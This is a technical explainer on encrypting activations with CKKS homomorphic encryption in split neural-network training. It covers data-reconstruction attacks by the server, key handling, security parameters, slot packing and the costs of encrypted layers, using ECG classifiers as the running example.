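# Homomorphic encryption of activations in split neural-network training: what the server can and cannot learn

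## Split training and what unencrypted activations reveal

Split learning trains one neural network on two computers. A client, such as a hospital, holds private data and runs the network's first layers, and a server with more computing power runs later layers. The client sends the server the outputs of its own layers, called activations, instead of its raw records, but the server can often reconstruct the records from them. One proposed defense is to encrypt the activations with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on ciphertexts, so that the server can compute on input it cannot read. However, the server also receives other messages during training, and what it can learn depends on all of them.

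### Training a network on two computers

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights and biases, and passes on the results, called activations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a bias to each output. A convolution layer slides a short row of weights, called a kernel, along the input and computes a weighted sum at every position. Fixed non-linear functions sit between these layers, because without them a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single one. In a classifier, the last step is the softmax, which turns the outputs into a probability for each class.

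Training compares those probabilities with the correct answer, called the label. A loss function expresses the error as one number. The gradient contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, working from the output back to the input, and training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The software processes samples in small groups called batches, and one pass through all the batches is an epoch.

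Computing the gradient of a layer's weights requires only the layer's input activations and the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. Two computers can therefore train one network by passing activations forward and derivatives back, without sharing their weights. The arithmetic is the same as on one machine. Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, trained a heartbeat classifier first whole and then split, from the same starting weights, and got 98.9% accuracy both times.

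In the basic, or "vanilla", split, the client holds the data and the weights of the first layers, and the server holds the rest of the weights. For each batch, the client sends its activations and the labels to the server. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, updates its own layers and returns the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations, which the client uses to update its layers. The server therefore has every label. This is a problem in medicine, where the label may be the diagnosis, as Khan and Michalas (2025) note in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*.

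In the U-shaped split, the end of the network moves back to the client, so the client runs the first and last layers and computes the loss, while the server runs only the middle layers. The client sends activations to the server and receives the server's outputs. It uses them to compute the loss, sends the derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs, and receives the derivative with respect to its activations. The data and labels both stay with the client. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes further variants with several clients or several servers, but one client and one server are enough to show how the encrypted protocols work.

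### Notation and a running example

In those protocols the server usually holds a single linear layer, because homomorphic encryption is slow and copes badly with non-linear functions. Its input is the activation map A, with one row for each of the n samples in the batch and one column for each of d features. With a weight matrix W and biases b it computes

Z = AW + b,

an n by m matrix with one column per class. The client applies the softmax to Z, computes the loss, and differentiates it to get the output gradient G, which has the same shape as Z.

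Everything in the backward pass follows from A, W and G. The weight that links feature j to class k affects the loss through every sample in the batch, so its derivative is the sum, over the samples, of feature j times the entry of G for class k. For all weights together, this gives the gradient AᵀG. The bias gradient is the sum of the rows of G, and the client needs the derivative GWᵀ for its own layers.

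Much of this work uses a heartbeat classifier as its example. *Split Ways* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023) trains it on the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a collection of electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings from 47 people made between 1975 and 1979. The paper uses a version that Abuadbba and colleagues had cut into single beats, with 13,245 for training and 13,245 for testing. Each beat is a series of 128 time steps and belongs to one of five classes: normal, two kinds of bundle branch block, and two kinds of premature contraction.

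The client runs two convolution layers. The first has 16 kernels of width 7, and the second has 8 output channels with kernels of width 5. Each layer is followed by a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, and a max pooling step, which shortens the signal by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. For each heartbeat, the client sends the server 8 channels of 32 numbers, or 256 activations. The server's linear layer turns them into five outputs using 256 × 5 weights and 5 biases, or 1,285 parameters. *A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023), a longer treatment of the same protocol, reports 2,061 parameters for the whole network.

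With their batch size of four, the quantities have these sizes:

| Symbol | Meaning | Size | Heartbeat example | Who computes or holds it without encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Activation map | n × d | 4 × 256 | Client computes it, server receives it |
| W, b | Server layer | d × m, and m | 256 × 5, and 5 | Server |
| Z | Outputs | n × m | 4 × 5 | Server computes it, client receives it |
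| G | Output gradient | n × m | 4 × 5 | Client computes it, server receives it |
| AᵀG | Weight gradient | d × m | 256 × 5 | Server |
| GWᵀ | Gradient at the cut | n × d | 4 × 256 | Server computes it, client receives it |

This network is very small, and the server does only one small matrix product, which saves the client little work. Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) concede in *Split Without a Leak* that this goes against the point of split learning. They accept it because of the present limits of homomorphic encryption and leave running more of the network on the server to future work.

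### What the server may do

Whether a design protects the client depends on the kind of server it faces. A semi-honest server, which many papers call honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. It may keep every message, inspect its own weights, use outside data and privately train other models. A malicious server may also deviate from the protocol, for example by sending the client false gradients.

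The best-known malicious attack on split learning is feature-space hijacking. As *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the server replaces the gradient it should return to the client with one that trains the client's layers to map private data into a feature space the server can already invert. This attack is powerful but easy to notice. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) compares such an attack with and without a detector that checks the similarity of the returned gradients and stops training when they look wrong. With the detector on, the attacker's reconstructions were poor. This kind of check cannot detect a semi-honest server, because that server sends correct gradients.

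### Why keeping the raw data at home is not enough

Activations are a function of the input, and the loss measures only classification error, so nothing in ordinary training removes information that would identify a patient. In a convolutional layer, each number in a channel is a weighted sum over a short stretch of the heartbeat, and the numbers keep their order in time. If the weights happen to act as a mild smoothing filter, the channel is a shortened copy of the heartbeat.

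Khan and colleagues plotted the output of the client's second convolution layer beneath the original ECG beats and found "exceedingly similar patterns" in some of the channels. They saw a weaker resemblance on a second ECG dataset, PTB-XL, and suggested that the network's convolutions may not have learned useful filters yet, since its training accuracy was only 72.65% after ten epochs. If they are right, a better-trained network would leak more of the input signal.

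Abuadbba and colleagues had already measured the resemblance in 2020, in split learning without encryption. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 for independent signals to 1 for fully dependent ones, and averaged it over 10,000 heartbeats. The most revealing channels scored 0.89. They then tried two defences. The first was to add convolution layers on the client, but even eight layers lowered the top score only to 0.69, and each one gave the client more of the work that split learning is meant to take off it. The second was to add random noise to the activations in the amounts that differential privacy prescribes, where a lower value of the parameter ε means more noise. At ε = 1, the strongest setting they tried, the noise hid the heartbeats in every channel but cut accuracy from 98.9% to 50%. That is better than the roughly 23% from always guessing one of the larger classes,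 but too low for clinical use.

This is evidence only of resemblance. Abuadbba and colleagues did not build an attack that reconstructs heartbeats from activations; their "reconstructions" are the channels themselves. Later attacks have made it hard to argue that deeper cuts, or images in place of one-dimensional signals, would be safe enough in practice.

### Attacks on images and text

Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied a semi-honest server and a network cut fairly deep in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. The server cannot query the client's layers, so it trains an imitation of them. It passes its own labelled images, which come from the same domain as the client's but do not overlap with them, through the imitation and then through its own part of the network, and adjusts the imitation until the predictions are correct. At the same time,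 it trains a decoder that turns the imitation's activations back into images. This fails on its own because the imitation fits the server's images but behaves differently from the client's layers. The attack therefore adds a discriminator, a network trained to tell real client activations from imitated ones, and penalises the imitation whenever the discriminator succeeds. A second discriminator does the same for the decoder's images.

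With 15 of the network's 20 layers on the client's side, the server rebuilt images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with a mean squared error below 0.025. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the typical error was under 0.16. In the U-shaped split, where the client keeps the labels and the final layers, the server also trained a stand-in for those layers and used it to infer over 98% of the labels.

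The server needs only a small amount of suitable data of its own. When Zhu and colleagues shrank the server's dataset to a twentieth the size of the client's, the error in the plain split rose only from 0.0212 to 0.0297. Public collections of heartbeat data, such as MIT-BIH, also exist.

Language models are more vulnerable, because the attacker may not have to imitate the client's layers. Clients commonly fine-tune a published model, which means training it a little further on their own text. According to *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a server can attack using its own copy of the published model, even if the client withholds the new weights.

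Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured what such an attacker can recover. They split GPT-2, a twelve-layer language model from 2019, after its sixth layer and trained the client's model on 128 passages of Wikipedia text, each 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The attacker observed without interfering. It had the published GPT-2 weights and 32 public passages, and tried to reconstruct 256 others it had never seen. It used the public passages to fit a linear map from activations to tokens, which gave it 32 candidate tokens for each position. It then built each passage from left to right, running the candidates through its copy of the client's layers and keeping those whose activations best matched the observed ones.

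The first attacker recovered 94.20% of the tokens from activations alone. A second attacker also saw the gradients at the cut, the counterpart of GWᵀ, and used them to generate half of the candidates, since the gradient at one position contains information about the next token. This attacker recovered 97.38% of the tokens. The share of passages rebuilt without a single error rose from 13.71% to 37.77%, because small differences per token compound over 32 tokens. As a control, Politis and Pappas gave the attacker the gradient of a different passage. Recovery fell to 93.91%, slightly worse than with no gradient, so the gain comes from the information in the gradient.

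They also tested a defence that blends each activation with a decoy. Exact copies fell to at most 1.48% of passages, but the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens, and the trained model predicted new text noticeably worse. The study covers small models and short passages. The heartbeat client, by contrast, trains its layers from scratch, so an attacker has no published copy of them to use, and the imitation attack is the better guide for that case.

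Researchers are still developing defences that don't use encryption. In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) have the client send a random projection of its activations, with as few as 128 numbers in place of 4,096. At best this made reconstruction about seven times worse, and the network kept more than 95% of its original accuracy. But they offer no formal guarantee, and they acknowledge that the projection may retain some information about individual samples. For formal confidentiality they point to cryptography, which they say takes orders of magnitude more computation.

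### Encrypting the activations

Khan and colleagues proposed this approach in *Split Ways*. The client encrypts the activations A before sending them and keeps the decryption key. The server computes AW + b on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted Z, which the client decrypts to compute the loss. The method adds no noise for privacy, and the server has no unencrypted channels to plot. According to the paper, the encrypted activations reveal nothing about the raw data.

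This is true of that one message as long as the encryption holds, but training needs more than one. After every batch, the server must update W using AᵀG, where A is the matrix the client has just encrypted and G is the output gradient. Either the server computes this product under encryption, which makes its weights encrypted too, or it receives the product in readable form. Whether encrypting A prevents the leak depends on that choice and on how much G reveals by itself.

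## The keys and what each lets its holder do

The client generates every key before training starts. It keeps the secret key, which decrypts, and sends the others to the server. The server can then encrypt its own numbers and compute on the client's ciphertexts, but it cannot read the client's activations or the result of its computation.

### Who holds which key

*CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that keeps the server's weights encrypted, and defines the encryption scheme as a small set of operations. Key generation produces a public key and a secret key. Encryption uses the public key to turn a message into a ciphertext. Decryption, the only operation that needs the secret key, turns the ciphertext back into the message. Evaluation takes ciphertexts and produces a new one that decrypts to the sum or product of the original messages.

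Some operations on ciphertexts need extra keys, called evaluation keys. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives a longer ciphertext, and a relinearization key lets the server shrink it to the normal length. Galois keys let the server rotate the numbers inside a ciphertext, which it must do to add them together. A server that can read its own weights only multiplies ciphertexts by known numbers, so it doesn't need the relinearization key.

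The client makes the evaluation keys from the secret key, but they contain that material only in encrypted form. The documentation of Sunscreen, a company that makes tools for homomorphic encryption, describes evaluation keys as safe to share freely. The safety of sharing them relies on an extra assumption, which cryptographers generally accept, that the scheme stays secure when it encrypts information about its own secret key.

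The heartbeat protocols use TenSEAL, an open-source library (Benaissa, Retiat and colleagues, 2021). Its context object generates and stores all of these keys along with the scheme's parameters. In the protocol of Khan and colleagues, the client creates a private context and sends the server a public one, which has the same parameters but no secret key. Khan and colleagues list only the public key among the public context's contents, but TenSEAL uses rotations to multiply an encrypted vector by an unencrypted matrix, so a server that does this multiplication also needs Galois keys. Both contexts are the same kind of object, and a client that sent the private one by mistake would let the server decrypt everything.

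### A toy encryption

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with single numbers. Take 7 as the secret key and 10007 as the modulus, which means that both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 10007. To encrypt a number x, the client picks a random number u and a small error e, called noise, and computes

v = 7u + 100x + e (mod 10007).

The ciphertext is the pair (u, v), where v = 7u + 100x + e. The term 7u masks the message x, and the factor 100, called the scale, makes the message large relative to the noise e. Anyone who knows the secret, 7, can compute v − 7u, which leaves 100x + e, and then divide by 100 to recover x approximately.

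To encrypt 3, suppose the client picks u = 1234 and e = 2. Then 7 × 1234 = 8638, and adding 300 and 2 gives the ciphertext (1234, 8940). To encrypt 5, suppose it picks u = 4321 and e = 1. Then 7 × 4321 = 30247, which leaves a remainder of 226, and adding 500 and 1 gives (4321, 727).

Suppose these are two activations, and the server's weights for one output are 2 and 4. The correct output is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. The server applies its weights to each half of the ciphertexts:

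- First half: 2 × 1234 + 4 × 4321 = 19752, which leaves 9745.
- Second half: 2 × 8940 + 4 × 727 = 20788, which leaves 774.

The server returns (9745, 774). The client computes 774 − 7 × 9745 = −67441 and adds 10007 seven times to get 2608. Dividing by 100 gives 26.08, which is 26 plus a little noise. The extra 8 in 2608 is the original noise after weighting, 2 × 2 + 4 × 1.

The server used the two ciphertexts, its own weights and the modulus. It didn't need the number 7, because the weighted sum of the masks is still 7 times the first half of the new ciphertext. The server can also add a bias without it. For a bias of 1, it adds 100 to the second half, giving (9745, 874), which decrypts to 27.08.

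So far the client has encrypted with the secret itself. A public key, which is essentially an encryption of zero, lets others encrypt too. In the toy example, it could be (2000, 3994), because 7 × 2000 leaves 3993 and the client adds noise of 1. To encrypt 5, the server multiplies both halves of this key by a small random number, say 3, adds fresh noise of 1 to the first half and 2 to the second, and then adds 500 to the second. The result, (6001, 2477), decrypts to 4.98. The server knows what this ciphertext contains because it chose the message, but that does not help it decrypt the client's ciphertexts.

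The toy is not secure, because an attacker could try all 10,007 possible secrets and keep the few for which the public key decrypts to almost zero. The toy also cannot handle fractional weights. To use a weight of 0.25, the server would have to scale it to 25, and the result would carry a scale of 100 × 100 = 10,000. An answer of 2 would become 20,000, which is larger than the modulus, so the client could not recover it.

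### From single numbers to CKKS

CKKS, the scheme in all of these protocols, replaces the toy example's numbers with long polynomials. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. In this problem, an attacker tries to find a secret list of numbers from many random lists, each given with its inner product with the secret, plus a small error, modulo q. The attacker could solve these linear equations by elimination if there were no errors, but elimination compounds the errors until they hide the answer. In the decision version of the problem, the attacker only has to tell such pairs from completely random ones.

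A public key built this way from lists of n numbers needs about n² numbers (OpenMined, *CKKS explained, Part 3*). CKKS therefore uses the ring version of the problem, in which the secret, the random part and the noise are polynomials with N coefficients. Multiplication follows the rule that Xᴺ equals −1, so a product also has N coefficients. The key then grows in proportion to N, and fast multiplication takes roughly N log N steps. The extra structure could in principle help an attacker, but *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody knows how to exploit it, and therefore estimates security as if the problem were ordinary learning with errors.

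Whoever sets up CKKS chooses the ring size N, the coefficient modulus q and the scale. N is a power of two, and one ciphertext holds up to N/2 real numbers. The modulus q is a product of primes, which are specified in the software by their lengths in bits, so [40, 20, 20] means a modulus of about 80 bits. The scale works like the 100 in the toy example but is much larger, for example 2²¹, or about two million. After a multiplication, the server divides the ciphertext by one of the primes to bring the scale back down. This uses up the prime, so a longer computation needs a longer modulus.

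The noise is much smaller than these numbers. Its coefficients typically come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The coefficients of the secret are usually −1, 0 or 1, which still leaves 3⁸¹⁹² possible secrets when N is 8,192.

### How large the modulus may be

A larger modulus allows more computation but weakens the encryption. The noise stays the same size, so it shrinks relative to the modulus, and the attacker's equations become closer to exact. A larger ring restores security by adding unknowns, but it makes arithmetic slower and ciphertexts bigger.

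Bossuat and colleagues calculated the largest safe modulus for each ring size with the Lattice Estimator, a program that estimates the cost of known attacks. Their 128-bit level requires every attack in their calculation to take more than 2¹²⁸ basic operations, comparable to trying every key of a 128-bit cipher. The limit covers the whole modulus, including any primes that only the evaluation keys use. This table compares it with published parameter sets, assuming secrets with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1:

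| Parameter set | N | Primes (bits) | Modulus (bits) | 128-bit limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 8,192 | 60, 40, 40, 60 | 200 | 214 |
| Khan and colleagues | 8,192 | 40, 21, 21, 40 | 122 | 214 |
| Khan and colleagues | 4,096 | 40, 20, 20 | 80 | 106 |
| Khan and colleagues | 4,096 | 40, 20, 40 | 100 | 106 |
| Khan and colleagues | 2,048 | 18, 18, 18 | 54 | 53 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 8,192 | 40, 21, 21, 21, 40 | 143 | 214 |
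| Nguyen and colleagues | 16,384 | 40, 21, 21, 21, 40 | 143 | 430 |

Only the smallest set misses the limit, by one bit, which leaves its security margin slightly short. That set dates from 2023, before this table existed, and was not useful anyway because the classifier trained with it reached only 22.65% accuracy. Kanpak and colleagues used rings from 8,192 to 65,536 and chose their parameters to match the older *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* of 2018.

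Despite its name, that document is not a formal standard. The community that adopted it now lists the 2024 tables as more up to date on its *Security Guidelines* page. Bossuat and colleagues call the older parameters "somewhat outdated" because attacks have improved since. Their own tables leave out sparse secrets, in which most coefficients are zero, and the community is still working on guidance for those. This omission affects long encrypted computations, because many implementations use sparse secrets for bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext that has used up its primes. Researchers have trained transformer models to recover some sparse secrets, but only for dimensions up to 1,024 and relatively large moduli. Bossuat and colleagues say it is unclear whether this could work against the parameters that homomorphic encryption uses.

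Newer cryptanalysis could change these limits. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses they had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. This is indirectly reassuring for CKKS, because NIST's main standard for exchanging keys relies on a close relative of ring learning with errors, and a general attack on learning with errors would threaten both. However, an attack that works only with the larger moduli of homomorphic encryption might threaten CKKS without affecting the NIST standard. The weaknesses are also, according to the statement, unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, the family that CKKS belongs to, so those papers are more relevant to choosing CKKS parameters.

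A client also has to consider future attacks, because the server can store every ciphertext it receives, and breaking the encryption years later would expose the activations from today's training.

### What CPA security guarantees

The usual security guarantee for homomorphic encryption is CPA security, short for security against chosen-plaintext attacks. Its definition is a game. The attacker has the public key and can encrypt whatever it likes. It picks two messages of the same size and hands them to a challenger, who flips a fair coin, encrypts one of them and returns the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message it contains. A scheme is CPA-secure if, for every efficient attacker,

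Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount,

where "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security level rises. The attacker chooses both messages, so the guarantee holds even for one that has narrowed the possibilities down to two.

The public key is a random polynomial together with its noisy product with the secret. If ring learning with errors is hard, nobody can efficiently distinguish this key from two random polynomials. To encrypt a message, the sender multiplies both polynomials by a fresh small polynomial and adds noise to each product. The results look random for the same reason, and they still look random after the sender adds the message.

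### Can the server check a guess?

The server has the public key, so it can encrypt a guess at an activation, such as 3, and compare the result with the client's ciphertext. If encryption always gave the same output for the same message, a match would confirm the guess. The server could then recover any activation that took only a few hundred possible values by encrypting every value in advance and looking up the client's ciphertext.

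The simplified scheme in OpenMined's tutorial encrypts by adding the message directly to the public key, so the server could read the message by subtracting the key. That version is useful for explaining the algebra, but real CKKS draws a new random polynomial and new noise each time it encrypts.

In the toy example, the client's encryption of 3 was (1234, 8940). The server might guess that the message is 3 and use the public key to encrypt 3 as (4001, 8290), which doesn't match. It could then subtract its ciphertext from the client's to get (7240, 650), an encryption of the difference between the two messages. This decrypts to almost zero, but only someone with the secret key can see that. If the server had guessed 4 with the same random choices, it would have got (7240, 550), which looks just as much like an encryption of zero.

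CPA security rules out every efficient test of this kind. If the server had a test that could confirm a guess, it could win the CPA game by submitting its guess and some other message, then running the test on the ciphertext it got back.

This protection requires the client to use new random values for each encryption. If the client reused them for two activations, the server could subtract one ciphertext from the other, which would cancel the masks and leave the scaled difference between the activations. The protection also covers only what a server can learn from ciphertexts and the public keys. It does not apply to a gradient that the client sends unencrypted, or to a server that sees decrypted results.

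### What ciphertexts do not hide

In the CPA game, the two messages must be the same size because encryption does not hide how much data the client sends. The server also has to know the shape of the activation map to multiply the map by the server's weights. In the heartbeat example, the server therefore knows that each sample has 256 activations and that there are five classes, but not what the classes mean.

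The client and server also share the training settings, which in Khan and colleagues' protocol are the learning rate, batch size, number of batches and number of epochs. The server can multiply the batch size by the number of batches to get the size of the dataset to within one batch, which here is about 13,245 training heartbeats. That number could be sensitive for a hospital that trains on patients with one disease, and repeated training would let the server see how fast it grows.

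The server also sees when each message arrives, how long the client takes to respond and when training stops. The timing of the server's own encrypted arithmetic reveals nothing, because the program cannot take a different path depending on values it cannot read. The client's computations could leak information through timing, because they involve the secret key. Bossuat and colleagues note that researchers have attacked some implementations through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its running time or power use. CPA security does not cover those attacks.

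The server may control some of these settings. In Nguyen and colleagues' protocol, the client receives the training parameters from the server when it connects, so the server can choose the batch size.

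## Computing a linear layer on encrypted activations

In the heartbeat protocols, the server has its weights W and biases b in plaintext but receives the activation map A encrypted. To get an encryption of Z = AW + b, it multiplies the encrypted activations by its weights, sums the products and adds the biases. The toy example put one number in each ciphertext, but a CKKS ciphertext has slots for thousands, and the server's workload depends heavily on which number the client puts in which slot.

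### Operations on slots

CKKS offers only three basic operations on encrypted vectors (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, *Orion*, 2023). The server can add two vectors slot by slot, multiply them slot by slot, or rotate a vector, which shifts every value by the same number of places and wraps values from the end around to the start. It has no direct way to pick out one slot or sum the slots of a ciphertext.

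To encode numbers in slots, the client finds a polynomial whose values at a fixed set of points are those numbers, multiplies it by the scale and rounds the coefficients. When the server multiplies two such polynomials, their values multiply at every point, so one multiplication acts on all the slots at once. A constant polynomial has the same value at every point, so the server can use one to multiply every slot by the same weight.

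### Why known weights are cheap

As in the toy example, a ciphertext is a pair (u, v) for which v − su is approximately Δm, where s is the secret key, m the message and Δ the scale. If the server multiplies both halves by a known weight w, then

wv − s(wu) = w(v − su) ≈ Δwm.

The server multiplies each half of the ciphertext of m by the weight w, which gives an ordinary ciphertext of wm under the same secret key. These two multiplications require no special keys. A fractional weight needs its own scale factor.

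Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder because the secret appears in both:

(v₁ − su₁)(v₂ − su₂) = v₁v₂ − s(u₁v₂ + u₂v₁) + s²u₁u₂.

The server can compute v₁v₂, u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ and u₁u₂, which takes four polynomial multiplications. It now has three polynomials instead of two, and decrypting them requires s² as well as s. To get back to a two-polynomial ciphertext, the server uses the relinearization key, which contains an encrypted s². It splits u₁u₂ into pieces with small coefficients, to limit the noise, and multiplies each piece by a part of the key. This step, called key switching, involves many polynomial operations and accounts for most of the extra computation.

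Rotations need key switching too. To rotate the slots, the server replaces X with a power of X in both polynomials, which rearranges the points that correspond to the slots. The result would then decrypt only with a secret polynomial changed in the same way, so the server uses a Galois key to switch the result back to the original secret. Key switching makes rotations slow, so *Gazelle*, an early system for encrypted inference, uses matrix and convolution routines that its 2018 paper describes as minimizing them.

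### One feature per ciphertext

Suppose a batch has two samples with three features each, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 1). The server's layer has two outputs, with weights (2, 1, −1) and (1, 3, 2) and biases 1 and 2. The correct outputs are (2, 15) for the first sample and (13, 23) for the second.

In what can be called feature packing, each ciphertext holds one feature for the whole batch. The client sends encryptions of [1, 4], [2, 5] and [3, 1], and the server computes:

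- Output 1: 2 × [1, 4] + 1 × [2, 5] − 1 × [3, 1] + 1 = [2, 13]
- Output 2: 1 × [1, 4] + 3 × [2, 5] + 2 × [3, 1] + 2 = [15, 23]

Each result holds one output for both samples. The server did six multiplications by known numbers and six additions, including those for the biases. It did no rotations because it didn't have to combine different slots of the same ciphertext.

Khan and colleagues call this layout batch encryption and describe it as encrypting each column of a matrix as one ciphertext. Nguyen and colleagues also pack along the batch. The server performs the same number of operations for any batch that fits in the slots. With N = 8,192, each ciphertext has 4,096 slots, so the server could process 4,096 heartbeats with the same operations as four. At the usual batch size of four, the client leaves more than 99.9% of the slots empty.

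### One sample per ciphertext

In sample packing, each ciphertext holds all the features of one sample. The client pads the first sample with a zero, because the method works best with a power of two, and sends an encryption of [1, 2, 3, 0]. Imagine for simplicity that a ciphertext has only four slots. For the first output, the server does the following:

1. It multiplies by the weights: [1, 2, 3, 0] × [2, 1, −1, 0] = [2, 2, −3, 0].
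2. It rotates the result by two places and adds: [2, 2, −3, 0] + [−3, 0, 2, 2] = [−1, 2, −1, 2].
3. It rotates that by one place and adds: [−1, 2, −1, 2] + [2, −1, 2, −1] = [1, 1, 1, 1].
4. It adds the bias of 1 to get [2, 2, 2, 2].

Every slot now holds the correct output, 2. In a longer ciphertext with other slots in use, only the first slot is guaranteed to hold the correct sum.

Each rotation doubles how many products each partial sum covers, so three or four features take two rotations and 256 features take eight, by 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 places. The server repeats the procedure for every output of every sample. This table compares the two packings for the small example and for a batch of four heartbeats with 256 features and five outputs:

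| | Small example, feature packing | Small example, sample packing | Heartbeats, feature packing | Heartbeats, sample packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertexts sent to the server | 3 | 2 | 256 | 4 |
| Multiplications by known values | 6 | 4 | 1,280 | 20 |
| Rotations | 0 | 8 | 0 | 160 |
| Additions, including biases | 6 | 12 | 1,280 | 180 |
| Ciphertexts returned | 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

For small batches, sample packing greatly reduces what the client has to encrypt and send, but the server needs 160 rotations. With a batch of 64, the server would need 2,560 rotations, while the feature-packing counts would stay the same. Feature packing is therefore more suitable for large batches, and sample packing for small batches or single samples.

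### Using the empty slots

Sample packing needs fewer rotations if the client fills some of the empty slots with copies of the sample. In the small example, the client could send [1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0], and the server could multiply this by [2, 1, −1, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0], which contains the weights for both outputs. The same two rotations then sum each half, leaving 1 in the first slot and 13 in the fifth. For a heartbeat, five copies of 256 features take 1,280 of the 4,096 slots. One multiplication and eight rotations then give all five outputs, so a batch of four takes 32 rotations instead of 160.

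*Gazelle* uses a related layout. According to *SIMC 2.0* (2022), a later paper on secure inference, a layer with nᵢ inputs, nₒ outputs and n slots requires nᵢnₒ/n multiplications and log₂(n/nₒ) + nᵢnₒ/n − 1 rotations in this layout. With the five classes rounded up to eight and 2,048 slots, these formulas again give one multiplication and eight rotations per heartbeat.

Layers with many outputs need a different method. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, computing each output separately would take 2,048 rotations per sample. In the diagonal method, the server takes the diagonals of the weight matrix, wrapping around at the edge, and multiplies each one by a suitably rotated copy of the input. These products sum to the whole output vector, already in order for the next layer. This takes 256 rotations, one per diagonal. The server can also rotate the known diagonals before encoding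 them, which takes almost no computation and lets groups of diagonals share ciphertext rotations. By Ebel and colleagues' count, 16 groups of 16 diagonals would need about 32 rotations.

These savings depend on the server knowing its weights. In *CURE*, Kanpak and colleagues encrypt the weights, putting each row of the weight matrix in its own ciphertext. Computing each output then takes one multiplication of two ciphertexts and a tree of rotations. The server rotates the output to its proper slot, clears the other slots by multiplying by a mask with a one in that slot and zeros elsewhere, and adds the results for all outputs into one ciphertext.

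The server can multiply an encrypted matrix by a known vector without any rotations. For a 4 × 4 matrix, it multiplies each encrypted column by the matching entry of the vector and adds the four results. If two columns fit in one ciphertext, two multiplications are enough, but the result is two partial sums in different slots. The server returns both, and the client adds them after decryption.

### Scale and levels

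Fractional weights have their own scale, so if the weights and the activations both use a scale of 2²¹, their product has a scale of 2⁴². Rescaling divides the product by a prime close to 2²¹, which brings the scale back to about 2²¹.

In practice the server stores each large coefficient as a list of remainders, one for each prime. Rescaling removes one remainder from every list, which makes later operations faster. A ciphertext's level is the number of rescalings it still allows. Additions do not use up levels, but both inputs must have the same level and scale, so the server has to encode its biases to match the products.

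One of Khan and colleagues' parameter sets has primes of 40, 21, 21 and 40 bits. Microsoft SEAL, the library that TenSEAL uses, reserves the last prime for the evaluation keys. A new ciphertext therefore has an 82-bit modulus and allows two multiplications. The first 40-bit prime stays until the end so that the scaled result fits. Their smaller set of 40, 20 and 20 bits leaves one prime for rescaling, just enough for one linear layer.

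### Bootstrapping

When a ciphertext has no levels left, the server can refresh it by bootstrapping. The toy example shows why this is difficult. There, the client computed 774 − 7 × 9745 = −67441 and added the modulus, 10007, seven times to get the message. If the server just treated the ciphertext as having a much larger modulus, decryption would give −67441 instead. The server has to remove the unwanted multiple of 10007 under encryption, without knowing how large it is, by evaluating a polynomial that approximates taking a remainder.

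Bootstrapping itself uses levels, typically 13 to 15 according to Ebel and colleagues, so the original modulus must be large enough for both bootstrapping and the network's computation between bootstraps. Even thirteen primes of only 21 bits would make a modulus of 273 bits, above the 214-bit security limit for N = 8,192. Ebel and colleagues use a ring dimension of 65,536 with primes of about 40 bits, which leaves ten levels for the network after each bootstrap.

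An online client can refresh a ciphertext by decrypting it and encrypting it again, which takes less computation than bootstrapping. The U-shaped split already includes this step, because the server returns Z to the client after every forward pass and the client sends the next batch as new ciphertexts.

### Why the first protocols stop at one layer

The softmax requires exponentials and a division, and CKKS can only approximate both. The client can decrypt Z and compute the softmax with very little computation, and in the U-shaped split the client already computes the loss.

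A second linear layer on the server would be useful only with a non-linear function between the two layers. Evaluating that function on encrypted data would require more computation, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that approximating it could also reduce accuracy.

Even squaring, the simplest non-linear function, would require larger parameters. A linear layer, a square and another linear layer take three multiplications in a row. Three 20-bit primes for these multiplications, a 40-bit first prime and 20 bits for the evaluation keys would give a 120-bit modulus, above the 106-bit limit for N = 4,096. The client would have to use N = 8,192, which doubles the length of every polynomial.

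### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

Additions and multiplications can produce only polynomials. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, is not a polynomial, so an encrypted network needs a substitute. Benaissa and colleagues used squaring in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with one convolution and two linear layers. It classified 97.4% of the encrypted test images correctly, against 97.7% without encryption. By their count, the network needs six multiplications in a row. To support these, they used a ring of dimension 8,192 and a 206-bit modulus, which is close to the limit for a ring of that size.

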